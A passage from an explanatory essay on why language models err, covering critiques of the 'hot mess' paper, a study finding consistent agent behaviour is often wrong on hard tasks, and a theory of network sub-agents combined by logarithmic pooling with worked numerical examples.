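Even the link with length has more than one explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model produces it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* conjectures that models lose track of early information, fail to look for information they need, or resolve a conflict between principles badly. Only the last resembles competition between circuits, and according to the post it is probably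 the rarest. The post suggests repeating the important information just before the decision to see whether the error disappears.

Consistency is an unreliable sign of correctness. In 8,000 runs of AI agents, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that models which repeated the same actions were right more often overall, but on the hardest tasks, 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behaviour were wrong. The game picture allows for this, because a wrong circuit much stronger than its rivals produces the same wrong answer every time. Any other account in which a model can learn a wrong rule also allows for it.

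### When combined sub-agents all gain

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats the parts of a network as agents with preferences. Each sub-agent is a probability distribution over possible outputs, and it values each output by a score, the logarithm of the probability it gives that output. The network combines the sub-agents by logarithmic pooling, which raises each sub-agent's probabilities to the power of a weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same as adding the sub-agents' weighted scores, as circuit outputs are added in the example of +3 and −2.

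A sub-agent gains from joining if the combined distribution gives it a higher expected value than its own distribution does. With only two possible outputs, two sub-agents that disagree can never both gain. If they give "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the combined probability lies in between, so the sub-agent at 0.9 gets its preferred answer less often. If one prefers "yes" and the other "no", both lose.

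With three outputs, both sub-agents can gain. Suppose one gives outputs X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the other gives them 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. Combining them with equal weights produces about 0.918, 0.041 and 0.041. This puts more probability on X, which both consider most likely, and raises each sub-agent's expected value from about −0.375 to −0.360. Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist whenever there are at least three outputs, but that no group can benefit in this way if the network averages the probabilities.

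These gains differ from the payoffs of the training game. Gradient descent raises the probability of the correct outputs in the data, whether or not a circuit's own distribution favours them. Lee and colleagues choose the logarithm because training uses it, but training applies it to the whole network's probabilities, not to each part's. Therefore, a coalition in which every sub-agent gains need not have a low loss, and training can strengthen a circuit that loses by their measure.

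The choice of weights also affects what counts as a sub-agent's own view. The total of +3 and −2 equals the equally weighted average of +6 and −4, so the first sub-agent's probability of "yes" could be 0.998 instead of the 0.953 that +3 alone implies. The network's probability of "yes" is 0.73 in both descriptions.

The theory implies that training a model to show a desirable persona more strongly requires a compensating change, such as strengthening an opposed persona, if the combined output must stay almost the same. In the two-circuit example, raising +3 to +3.3 while keeping the total at 1 means changing −2 to −2.3. This result assumes the output stays nearly fixed, but such training is often meant to change it.

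Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every output some probability can be split into any number of different sub-agents. They caution that these sub-agents need not correspond to circuits or to recognisable personas. To connect the theory with competing circuits, researchers would have to identify the circuits by other means and then measure each one's contribution to the output.
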